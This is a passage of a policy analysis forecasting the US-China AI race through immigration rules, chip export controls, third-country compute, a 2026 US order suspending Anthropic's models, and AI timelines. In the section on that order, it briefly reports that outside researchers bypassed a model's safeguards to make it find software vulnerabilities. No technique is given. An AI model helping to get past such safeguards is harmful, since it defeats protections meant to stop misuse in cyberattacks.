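- The government appealed in October, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). A third case, in which a judge in Washington had upheld the payment in December 2025, was also on appeal.

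The US immigration service has started approving H-1B petitions without the $100,000 fee but would collect it again if the government wins in court, according to *US Courts Block Trump's $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume* (2026). The default odds should therefore be estimated as if there were no fee, and a government win would count as a change in policy.

DHS has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that falls under the annual limit. Pabian Law (2026) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. It could do more damage than the original $100,000 fee. That fee mainly affected people outside the country, and foreign students who changed status inside the United States could avoid it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*. The proposed fee would apply to those students too, and most foreign AI researchers in America arrive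 as students.

Neither fee would stop OpenAI or Google from hiring someone they really want, since they pay many researchers several times either fee a year. The best-known researchers can also use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit. The fees would mostly hurt start-ups and young researchers who aren't yet well known. That might matter in the long run, because one of those researchers may go on to do important work.

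Foreign graduates can work for a year after finishing a degree, and for two more if they studied science or engineering. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the government has proposed substantial new fees for this work permission. DHS also tried to restrict changes of subject and to admit students for no more than four years at a time. Most doctorates take longer than that. A federal court struck the rule down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026), so students can still stay until their programme ends.

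Students from China face extra checks. In 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, and Biden kept the ban. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' links to China.

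Green cards, which give permanent residence, have long queues. No country's citizens can normally receive more than 7% of employment-based green cards each year, so applicants born in China often wait several years and those born in India can wait more than a decade. For most of them, the first step is labour certification, in which the employer shows that no suitable American is available. On 8 October 2026 the administration suspended this step for eight large employers, including Microsoft and Adobe. In November the Labor Department proposed requiring at least 90 days of recruitment before each application and setting stricter limits after layoffs, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026).

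Leading researchers can skip labour certification by applying for a green card based on their own record, but they still must wait in the queue for their country of birth. The queue matters more to the lead than the H-1B fees do, because it affects people who already work in American labs and have offers from elsewhere.

### How other countries recruit

In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreign science and technology graduates, who do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. It is unlikely to attract many leading AI researchers. China's best source of foreign-trained talent is its own citizens abroad, who need no visa to return. The government recruits them through schemes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries of over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Beijing also tries to keep talent from leaving. The *Wall Street Journal*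 reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

Britain's Global Talent visa lets recognised researchers come without a job offer, and in 2025 the government added a £54 million fund to recruit scientists and their teams. In July 2023 Canada opened 10,000 work permits to people on American H-1B visas and received enough applications to fill them in two days. Its 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. The European Union offers skilled employees a work permit called the Blue Card, and in 2025 it announced €500 million to attract scientists over three years.

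None of this had produced large net gains by 2025. On a monthly measure from Stanford HAI, Canada went from a strong inflow of top AI people around 2020 to a net loss of 7, and Germany had a net loss of 2. Most of the new money came too late to affect those figures. Demand for the Canadian permits suggests that many skilled people in America would move if another rich country made it easy, but applying takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to leave.

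### What studies of skilled migration have found

Economists have better evidence on skilled migration in general than on AI researchers, and their results don't all agree.

Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, used changes in the H-1B limit to test whether H-1B workers increase invention. Congress raised the limit from 65,000 to 115,000 and then to 195,000, and it fell back in 2004. Patents rose and fell most in the cities that relied most on H-1B workers, mainly among inventors with Indian and Chinese names. When the national number of H-1B workers grew by 10%, patents by these inventors grew by about 1 to 4% more in a city with a clearly higher reliance on the programme. The study found little effect on other inventors, so the immigrants added to the total number of patents.

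*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) used a stronger design and reached a less favourable conclusion. In each of two years, more applications arrived on the final day than there were visas left, and the government chose among them at random, so winners and losers should have differed only by luck. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and even the high end of the estimate was modest. Companies that won also hired fewer other workers than they otherwise would have.

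The lottery study is more convincing about how an extra H-1B worker affects the company that hires them. It can't detect benefits to other companies, such as ideas that spread through a city, which the Kerr and Lincoln study partly captures. The lottery also covered only late applications, many of them for ordinary programming jobs that someone else could fill, whereas an AI researcher whom several companies want is harder to replace.

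Companies that can't get visas for foreign workers can also move the jobs abroad. Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) compared American multinationals that depended heavily on H-1B workers with others after the limit on H-1B visas fell in 2004. For each visa they failed to get, the dependent companies hired about 0.4 more people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9 more. The jobs went mostly to Canada, India and China.

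Denying a researcher a visa doesn't always reduce the American lead in AI. A researcher who can't get an American visa and joins Google DeepMind in London still contributes to that lead, since DeepMind counts as American. The United States loses ground to China only when researchers join a Chinese company or leave the field. It does still lose the taxes that researchers abroad would have paid, the students they would have taught and any companies they might have founded in the country.

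*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studied scientists of much higher rank. After the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933, many chemists went to the United States. Patents by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' areas of chemistry, compared with the areas of other German chemists. The émigrés drew new people into their fields rather than making established American inventors more productive, so much of the benefit took years to appear.

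In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful?*, Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied a programme that offered young Chinese scientists abroad money and laboratories if they came home. It attracted very good researchers, though generally not the very best. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly on papers where they led the team. Larger budgets and teams explained the gain.

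SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, adds that the benefit of returning depends on the field. Chemists who returned to China did better than similar ones who stayed in the United States, life scientists did worse, and physicists had mixed results. Returnees also helped their collaborators. Chinese scientists who already had foreign co-authors did better research after their first paper with a returnee, and the improvement lasted.

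### What carries over to AI

All of these studies measured patents or papers, and none covered a field in which researchers depend on scarce chips. Three of their results probably still apply to AI. An exceptional researcher is worth far more than an average H-1B worker, whom a company can often replace. Much of a newcomer's value comes from the people they train or attract. Returnees do well only if they have enough resources, which in AI means compute.

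The United States has roughly nine times as much compute per top researcher as China, because it has about eight times the compute and slightly fewer top researchers. The comparison is rough, since most NeurIPS authors work at universities and never use a frontier cluster, but it suggests that a researcher who moves from San Francisco to Beijing takes more away from the American side than they add to the Chinese one. A good salary can't make up for the lost compute, although a lab such as DeepSeek, with fewer people and a decent cluster, may offer a talented newcomer more chips than a large American university could.

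So few people are involved that a country could admit all the most important ones without changing its general immigration policy. DeepSeek's seven papers had 356 authors, and only 31 people worked on all seven. If 5,000 people in the world mattered most, they would fill about 6% of one year's H-1B visas. Recognising them early is harder, since hardly anyone would have picked out the future founder of Moonshot AI among the students who arrived with him.

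### From researchers to months

The rule used earlier for automated researchers, that research speeds up as a fixed power of their number, can serve for people too. With the AI Futures Project's figures the power is about 0.47, so

pace = (number of researchers)^0.47,

measured against today's numbers. A country with 10% more researchers would therefore make algorithmic progress about 4.5% faster. If one country's pace is higher than the other's by a fraction x for T years, and nothing leaks, the lead grows by

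12 × x × T × ln(3) / ln(12) ≈ 5.3 × x × T months.

If a tenth of the researchers in America who studied in China moved back there, the United States would lose about 3.5% of its top researchers and China would gain 3%. American progress would be about 1.6% slower and Chinese progress 1.4% faster. After five years, the American lead would be 0.8 months shorter, or 0.4 months if half of the difference leaked. If half of these researchers moved, the lead would shrink by about 4 months, or 2 with the same leakage. An exodus that large would probably require mass expulsions or a war.

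This method treats all top researchers as equal, but one person with an important idea could contribute far more than the formula implies. Nobody can predict who that person will be or which country they will be in, so this possibility, like the theft of a model's weights, is part of the uncertainty about which country will lead.

### Do open borders let secrets out?

Supporters of tighter rules worry that a foreign researcher may take home secrets worth more than all their work in America. In January 2026, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres while building ties with Chinese companies. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires Chinese citizens to help the security services when asked, so even a loyal employee with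 family in China might come under pressure.

Most of the knowledge that leaves AI companies leaves legally, when employees change jobs. They aren't allowed to take files, but they still remember which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025.

If a leak gave Chinese labs six months of American algorithmic progress, the lead would shrink by about 2.7 months, several times as much as it would from losing a tenth of the researchers who studied in China. The security objection is therefore serious, and people who favour open immigration sometimes dismiss it too quickly.

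But it justifies keeping people out only if doing so makes such a leak much less likely. To make up for the 0.4 to 0.8 months lost by losing a tenth of these researchers, a restriction would have to lower the chance of a six-month leak by 15 to 30 percentage points. That seems unlikely, because spies can break in over the internet or recruit American citizens, and Chinese labs learn a lot from published papers. In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, Zwetsloot argues that restrictions by the United States alone will generally fail to stop technology transfer, and recommends working with allies on targeted measures. He also points out that Chinese officials see America's ability to keep Chinese talent as a serious obstacle to their plans.

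The Carnegie figures support him. If the United States had turned away all 100 researchers in that sample, it would have prevented ten from taking American experience back to China but lost the 87 who stayed, many of whom would have worked in China instead. According to a Hoover Institution summary of the DeepSeek research, visa limits on Chinese students could similarly speed up China's own training of researchers.

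Heavy-handed enforcement also does harm. After 2018, prosecutors brought well-publicised cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Labs can protect their most valuable code and results with less harm by limiting which employees, of any nationality, can see them.

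Openness clearly favours the United States when 87 people stay for every 10 who go to China. If half returned to China after a few years at a frontier lab, the case for restricting at least the most sensitive jobs would be much stronger.

### How much could the rules change the pace of progress?

Granting a visa or green card to an established researcher can have an effect within months, because the person is already trained. Student visas take years to have an effect: a student turned away in 2027 would have finished a doctorate in about 2032. If AI does most AI research by 2028, student visas will be largely irrelevant, but keeping the labs' current staff will be more urgent, because they will build and check the systems that replace them.

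More open immigration rules could add about 8% to the United States' stock of top AI people over five years, with a plausible range of 3 to 10%. The 8% estimate uses Stanford HAI's data and assumes that net migration returns to its 2022 peak, which would add almost 18,000 more people than the 2025 rate would.

Students are the best starting point for estimating the effect of tighter rules. About 30% of active AI researchers in the West are students, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science cited by The Economist. If two-thirds of the students in America are foreign and tighter rules halved the number of foreign students, the country would have about 10% fewer researchers after five years. The loss could be larger if established staff also left, and would be smaller if the rules were milder, so the range is 5 to 15%. The estimates below assume that half of the researchers America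 gains would otherwise have worked in China, and that half of those it loses go to China.

| After five years, compared with the rules of December 2026 | More open American rules | Tighter American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers in the United States | 3 to 10% more | 5 to 15% fewer |
| Top researchers in China | 1 to 4% fewer | 2 to 6% more |
| American algorithmic progress | 1 to 5% faster | 2 to 7% slower |
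| Chinese algorithmic progress | 1 to 2% slower | 1 to 3% faster |

These ranges are judgements and may overstate the effect on the leading labs, which can pay any likely fee and open offices abroad. Because the effect would build gradually, its average over the five years would be about half its final size. More open rules would add 0.3 to 0.9 months to the American lead by the end of 2031, and tighter rules would remove 0.5 to 1.4 months, before allowing for leaked ideas. Tighter rules could change the lead more, mainly because the United States already employs so many researchers who grew up elsewhere.

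## Could a country other than the United States or China lead, or decide who does?

No third country is likely to build the most capable AI system first, but a few can influence which country does. The United Kingdom, France, the Gulf states, South Korea, Japan and India have too little compute to lead on their own. But the Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean governments control exports that both the United States and China want.

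### How much compute do the challengers have?

A frontier training run now needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a lab needs many more to run experiments and serve customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the smallest of the five big American developers had the equivalent of 620,000.

The table shows one major publicly announced project, order or approval in each country, counting an Nvidia Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The figures are not national totals, and some of the chips have not arrived yet.

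| Country | Leading developers | Announced compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Isambard-AI supercomputer, 5,448 chips | About 5,000 |
| France | Mistral | 18,000 Blackwell chips near Paris | About 45,000 |
| UAE | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | American approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | About 90,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | 27,000 Nvidia chips, with deliveries into 2027 or later | About 100,000 |
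| South Korea | LG, Naver, SK Telecom | 260,000 Nvidia chips, announced in 2025 | About 650,000 |
| Japan | SoftBank, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | SoftBank's cluster of over 10,000 chips | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| India | Sarvam AI | 38,000 state-subsidised chips of several types | Up to 40,000 |

Among other countries, South Korea comes closest to leading. If all its chips arrived by the end of 2027 and went to a single project, and OpenAI's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would still have 17 times as much compute. By the formula used earlier, with effective compute growing 7.5-fold a year, the Korean project would be about 17 months behind. With an uncertainty of 9 months, it would have a 3% chance of being ahead of the United States.

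Even that is generous, because it assumes that Korea has equally good algorithms and can keep adding chips as fast as OpenAI does. The chips Nvidia promised would also be split among the government and four companies, which want them for different purposes. Mistral's 18,000 chips would leave it almost three years behind on the same assumptions.

Keeping up would also get more expensive every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. It also reports that two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems.

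The Gulf states have the most money to spare, but even they would struggle to match American spending. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had about $900 billion in assets at the end of 2024, while the big American cloud companies were expected to invest $764 billion in 2026 alone. Humain, the AI company the fund controls, already wants to rely less on its shareholders and is seeking $2.5 billion for a data centre fund, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

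Electricity is less of an obstacle for some of these countries. France exported about 90 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of roughly 10 gigawatts, and one frontier training run could need 4 gigawatts or more by 2030. Saudi Arabia's Humain aims for 3 gigawatts of data centres by then, though many customers would share them. Electricity is expensive in Britain and Japan, which makes them less attractive places to train a model.

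### How could a third country still lead?

A frontier AI company could move to another country, which became a little less far-fetched in 2026, when the US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist. According to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But a company that moved its headquarters to London or Abu Dhabi would leave most of its chips behind, often in data centres owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The US government could also forbid it to take its models. A few star researchers could leave more easily, but they would have to build a new lab.

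Another country might take the lead with a new method that needs far less compute. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he founded a company in Paris to develop an alternative. If he is right, a French company could get ahead, but probably not for long, because ideas spread within months and American labs could run the same method on many more chips. A new method would therefore give a country the lead in transformative AI only if it came just before transformative AI arrived or depended on something rivals couldn't copy.

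Several countries could also pool their resources. The European Union announced plans in 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all the chips were Blackwells, the five sites would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Governments would have to agree on one lab and one leader, though each would probably want a site at home. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling as part of a wider strategy but conclude that countries with little existing capability cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

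A coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea would have a better chance, because it could offer lithography machines and memory in exchange for AI chips. They would try only after a serious break with Washington. Coalitions probably account for about half of the 2% chance given earlier to all other countries, since governments can choose to form one without waiting for a breakthrough or a defection.

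### Which governments can hold up the chip supply?

A government has bargaining power if its companies sell something that buyers can't replace, but using that power gives buyers a reason to look for a replacement. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and began to make some of the chemicals at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

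**The Netherlands** has the clearest monopoly through ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. Under American pressure, it keeps those machines out of China, but it was slower to restrict older ones. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, while the Dutch rules took effect in September 2023, and ASML could deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of that year.

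In 2026 the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, an American bill that would stop ASML from servicing machines in China. The Dutch government can delay such a measure and bargain over the terms, but it may not be able to prevent it, because ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and the United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology.

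**Japan** dominates the supply of several chipmaking chemicals and of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material. In July 2023, nine months after the American rules, it restricted exports of 23 types of equipment without naming China as the target. Japan, like the Netherlands, preferred to write its own rules, and the United States accepted this. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from these equipment rules because they had their own controls, but did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

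**South Korea** could do the most to help China soon, because Huawei's main shortage is memory. If Korean memory let Huawei use the processors that SMIC could already make, Huawei's output might rise from 0.9 million to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a year. If China has 2 million today, the United States has 16 million and both would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, the extra chips would cut the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 8 to about 6.3. That would shorten the American lead by about a month and take about 3 percentage points off the odds that the United States leads.

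South Korea has strong reasons not to allow this. It relies on the American military, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to send equipment to their factories in China. The United States gave them open-ended permission in 2023 but replaced it with yearly approvals from 2026. South Korea could also refuse to sell memory to American companies, but its firms would lose their best customers, and Micron, their American competitor, would benefit.

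**Taiwan** could do the most damage to the United States by withholding TSMC's chips, but it is also the least able to threaten to do so, because it depends on American weapons and support against China. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules, though Huawei later found a way around the cutoff. In 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list.

Taiwan has used chips to put pressure on a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, but it suspended them two days later. Taiwan's leverage over the United States is more about timing. The government requires TSMC to keep its newest processes in Taiwan, so it can influence how quickly TSMC's Arizona fabs catch up.

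American power over these suppliers is growing. The BIS rule of November 2026 requires fabs and packaging companies anywhere in the world to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorised status. Designers based in Israel, among other places, can't qualify as authorised, according to Holland & Knight. So a country outside the favoured groups can't escape American control just by designing its own AI chip, because TSMC or Samsung would probably have to make it.

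Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chipmaking equipment matters most if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s. If it arrives by 2028, only Korean sales of memory chips could still make much difference.

### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to become major AI powers, but the United States decides how many advanced chips they get. The UAE has the better terms. Since 10 July 2026, its government agencies and approved companies have been able to import AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). All other companies there still need a licence, even if the government owns them.

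The list includes only two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The other eight are large American technology companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026). The two Emirati firms must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. If G42 became American, the UAE's best-known AI company would count as American under the definition used here, and the UAE would be further from leading.

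Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, and Saudi Arabia belongs to one of them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department had approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain. Humain's current plan with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 34 megawatts left for everyone else are less than 2% of what OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2025.

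Humain has a much larger target of 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, but its planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, had only 100 megawatts under construction in October 2026. The Saudi firm DataVolt will own and operate the campus. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to rent up to half of those 100 megawatts from late 2027.

The deals could strengthen the American lead if American companies rent the data centres and can't get enough electricity at home. But as long as chips are scarcer than electricity, each chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer for data centres in the United States. The Gulf governments could also cut off the electricity or seize a site, which would give them some power over the American companies that rent there.

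### Who controls a data centre abroad?

Both the country where a data centre is located and the home country of the company that runs it can regulate it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies had almost none, though the data on China are poor.

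The true American share of the AI projects may be higher, because the study could not identify an operator for a quarter of the investment. American companies accounted for about three quarters of the rest. The figures rely on press reports, use investment as a stand-in for compute, and end in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals. Even so, they suggest that the operators of many "sovereign" data centres would have to obey orders from the US government. A government that wants to keep control needs a domestic operator and a domestic site, and it will still depend on foreign chips.

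### The order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off access to models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to selected partners for cyber defence.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put the models under export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including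 Americans.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of trusted organisations. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models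 for testing and quick warnings about misuse.

The order went further than earlier American controls on models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has since withdrawn, would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to a model on the company's servers, and the order treated even that access as subject to licensing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. No standing rule now requires a licence for model weights, but the government can impose that requirement by letter within hours.

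Critics accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release freely but objected to the method. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not like "the government picking the customers" (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

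### What can allies do about it?

The order did not exempt allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic had widened early access for Indian companies only days before the order.

An interruption of less than three weeks did little harm, and the government had a reason to end it quickly because American customers had lost access too. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and the government may not have that reason to end it. A long ban would still hurt the American lead, because foreign researchers inside American labs could not use the models they work on.

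Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, and keep open models as a backup. A downloaded model keeps working whatever Washington decides. But the best open models are mostly Chinese, and they are weaker than the best American models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, completed every step of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The same test indicates how useful a model is for testing defences. China could also stop publishing its best models, and the United States might press allies to stop using them.

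A guarantee of access would be worth more, and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment and memory are best placed to get one. The Dutch government, for example, could ask for this guarantee in return for ending ASML's service in China. Britain and India have less to trade, so they have more reason to pay for a backup.

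## How much would each policy move the odds, and by when?

A policy's effect depends mostly on when transformative AI arrives. Rules on selling and renting chips matter most if it arrives by 2028, controls on chipmaking machines matter most if it arrives around 2032, and immigration rules probably matter most if it arrives around 2040. New fab subsidies would add little at any of these dates, unless Taiwan were blockaded for a very long time.

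### When will transformative AI arrive?

Most forecasters predict an ability that they expect to lead to transformative AI, such as doing AI research without human help, rather than transformative AI itself.

The earliest dates come from AI companies and from people who model how AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away but now expects it in 2028 or 2029.

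The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

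The group was much less sure three months earlier. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that one of its members, Brendan Halstead, saw a 60% chance of reaching an easier milestone by January 2030. That milestone is AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers.

The main reason for the change was an 11-week study of Anthropic's research by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic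 in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a middle date. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, but it dates from February and so doesn't include the findings at Anthropic. A date of 2032 also suits someone who expects AGI around 2030 and thinks companies will need a couple of years to put it to use.

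The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts and forecasters in April and May. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%.

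The same panel gave a higher probability when asked how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040, a question closer to transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least a "technology of the millennium", a category that includes agriculture.

Recent experience favours the forecasts with earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that people with strong forecasting records had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. The panel expected the best AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model reached the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

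In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for later dates. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the fast forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat 2028 as settled, but Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, so he doesn't refute METR's finding there.

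The calculations below use the ends of 2028, 2032 and 2040. Each date is a serious possibility, and evidence from late 2026 has made 2028 more likely.

### How long does each policy take to work?

| Policy | Example | Delay before it has much effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting rented chips | The rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its release | Weeks to months |
| Allowing chip sales | Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025 and BIS issued the rule five weeks later, but very few chips had sold by July | Months |
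| Controls on chipmaking machines | China has lacked EUV machines since 2019, and by 2026 SMIC's best process fitted half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's | Two to seven years |
| Immigration rules | Canada filled 10,000 permits in two days in 2023 but was losing top AI people by 2025 | One to five years |
| Fab subsidies | TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024 | Four to five years |

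Even the fastest of these rules had a transition period. WilmerHale explains that shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The 90-day grace period for data centres with existing Chinese customers runs until mid-February 2027.

Governments can also spend years deciding what to restrict. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the boom in renting chips to China from Southeast Asia back to the early 2020s. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already banned this, which would mean it left the ban unenforced for three years. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also criticizes officials for taking months to stop sales of chips suited to running models, despite warnings. A rule that works within weeks may come too late for 2028 if the argument over it lasts until 2027.

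### The odds at three dates

The calculation uses the same formulas for the lead and the odds as before, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year and a compute ratio of 8. It counts copying as half a doubling of China's compute, which divides the ratio by √2 and gives an American lead of 8.4 months. The uncertainty, σ, is 4√t months, or about 6 months at the end of 2028, 10 at the end of 2032 and 15 at the end of 2040.

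Each policy changes one of these inputs:

- **Chip rules.** By the end of 2028, looser rules lower the ratio to between 4 and 6 and tighter rules raise it to between 11 and 14. The effect on the lead is half as large by 2032, when China might make half its own computing power, and a quarter as large by 2040.
- **Equipment and memory controls.** By the end of 2028, looser controls would give China 1.5 to 2.5 million more H100-equivalents, and tighter ones 0.5 to 1 million fewer. If China then had about 20 million, the ratio would be 7.1 to 7.4 or 8.2 to 8.4. By 2032, looser controls would roughly double China's stock of home-made chips and tighter ones would halve it. Depending on whether China makes half or all of its compute, the ratio would be 4 to 5.3 or 10.7 to 16. By 2040 either policy could leave it anywhere from 6 to 11, because controls might have helped to create a strong Chinese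 toolmaking industry.
- **Immigration rules.** These change how fast each country's algorithms improve. The effect builds up over five years and then stays constant, and half of any advantage leaks. More open American rules would add 0.2 to 0.6 months to the lead by the end of 2032 and 0.7 to 2.1 by 2040. Tighter rules would remove 0.4 to 1.0 months and then 1.2 to 3.2.
- **Fab subsidies.** A law passed in 2027 would produce few chips before 2032. By 2040, it might let an extra 10% of the world's AI chip production survive a blockade. At 1 to 3% a year, the chance of at least one blockade by then is 13 to 35%.

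To see how one figure in the table comes about, take looser chip rules in 2028, with the ratio falling to 4. Dividing by √2 for copying leaves 2.83. Then

lead = 12 × ln(2.83) / ln(12) = 5.0 months,

odds = Φ(5.0 / 6) = 80%.

With a ratio of 8, the same steps give 8.4 months and 92%, so the policy costs the United States 12 percentage points.

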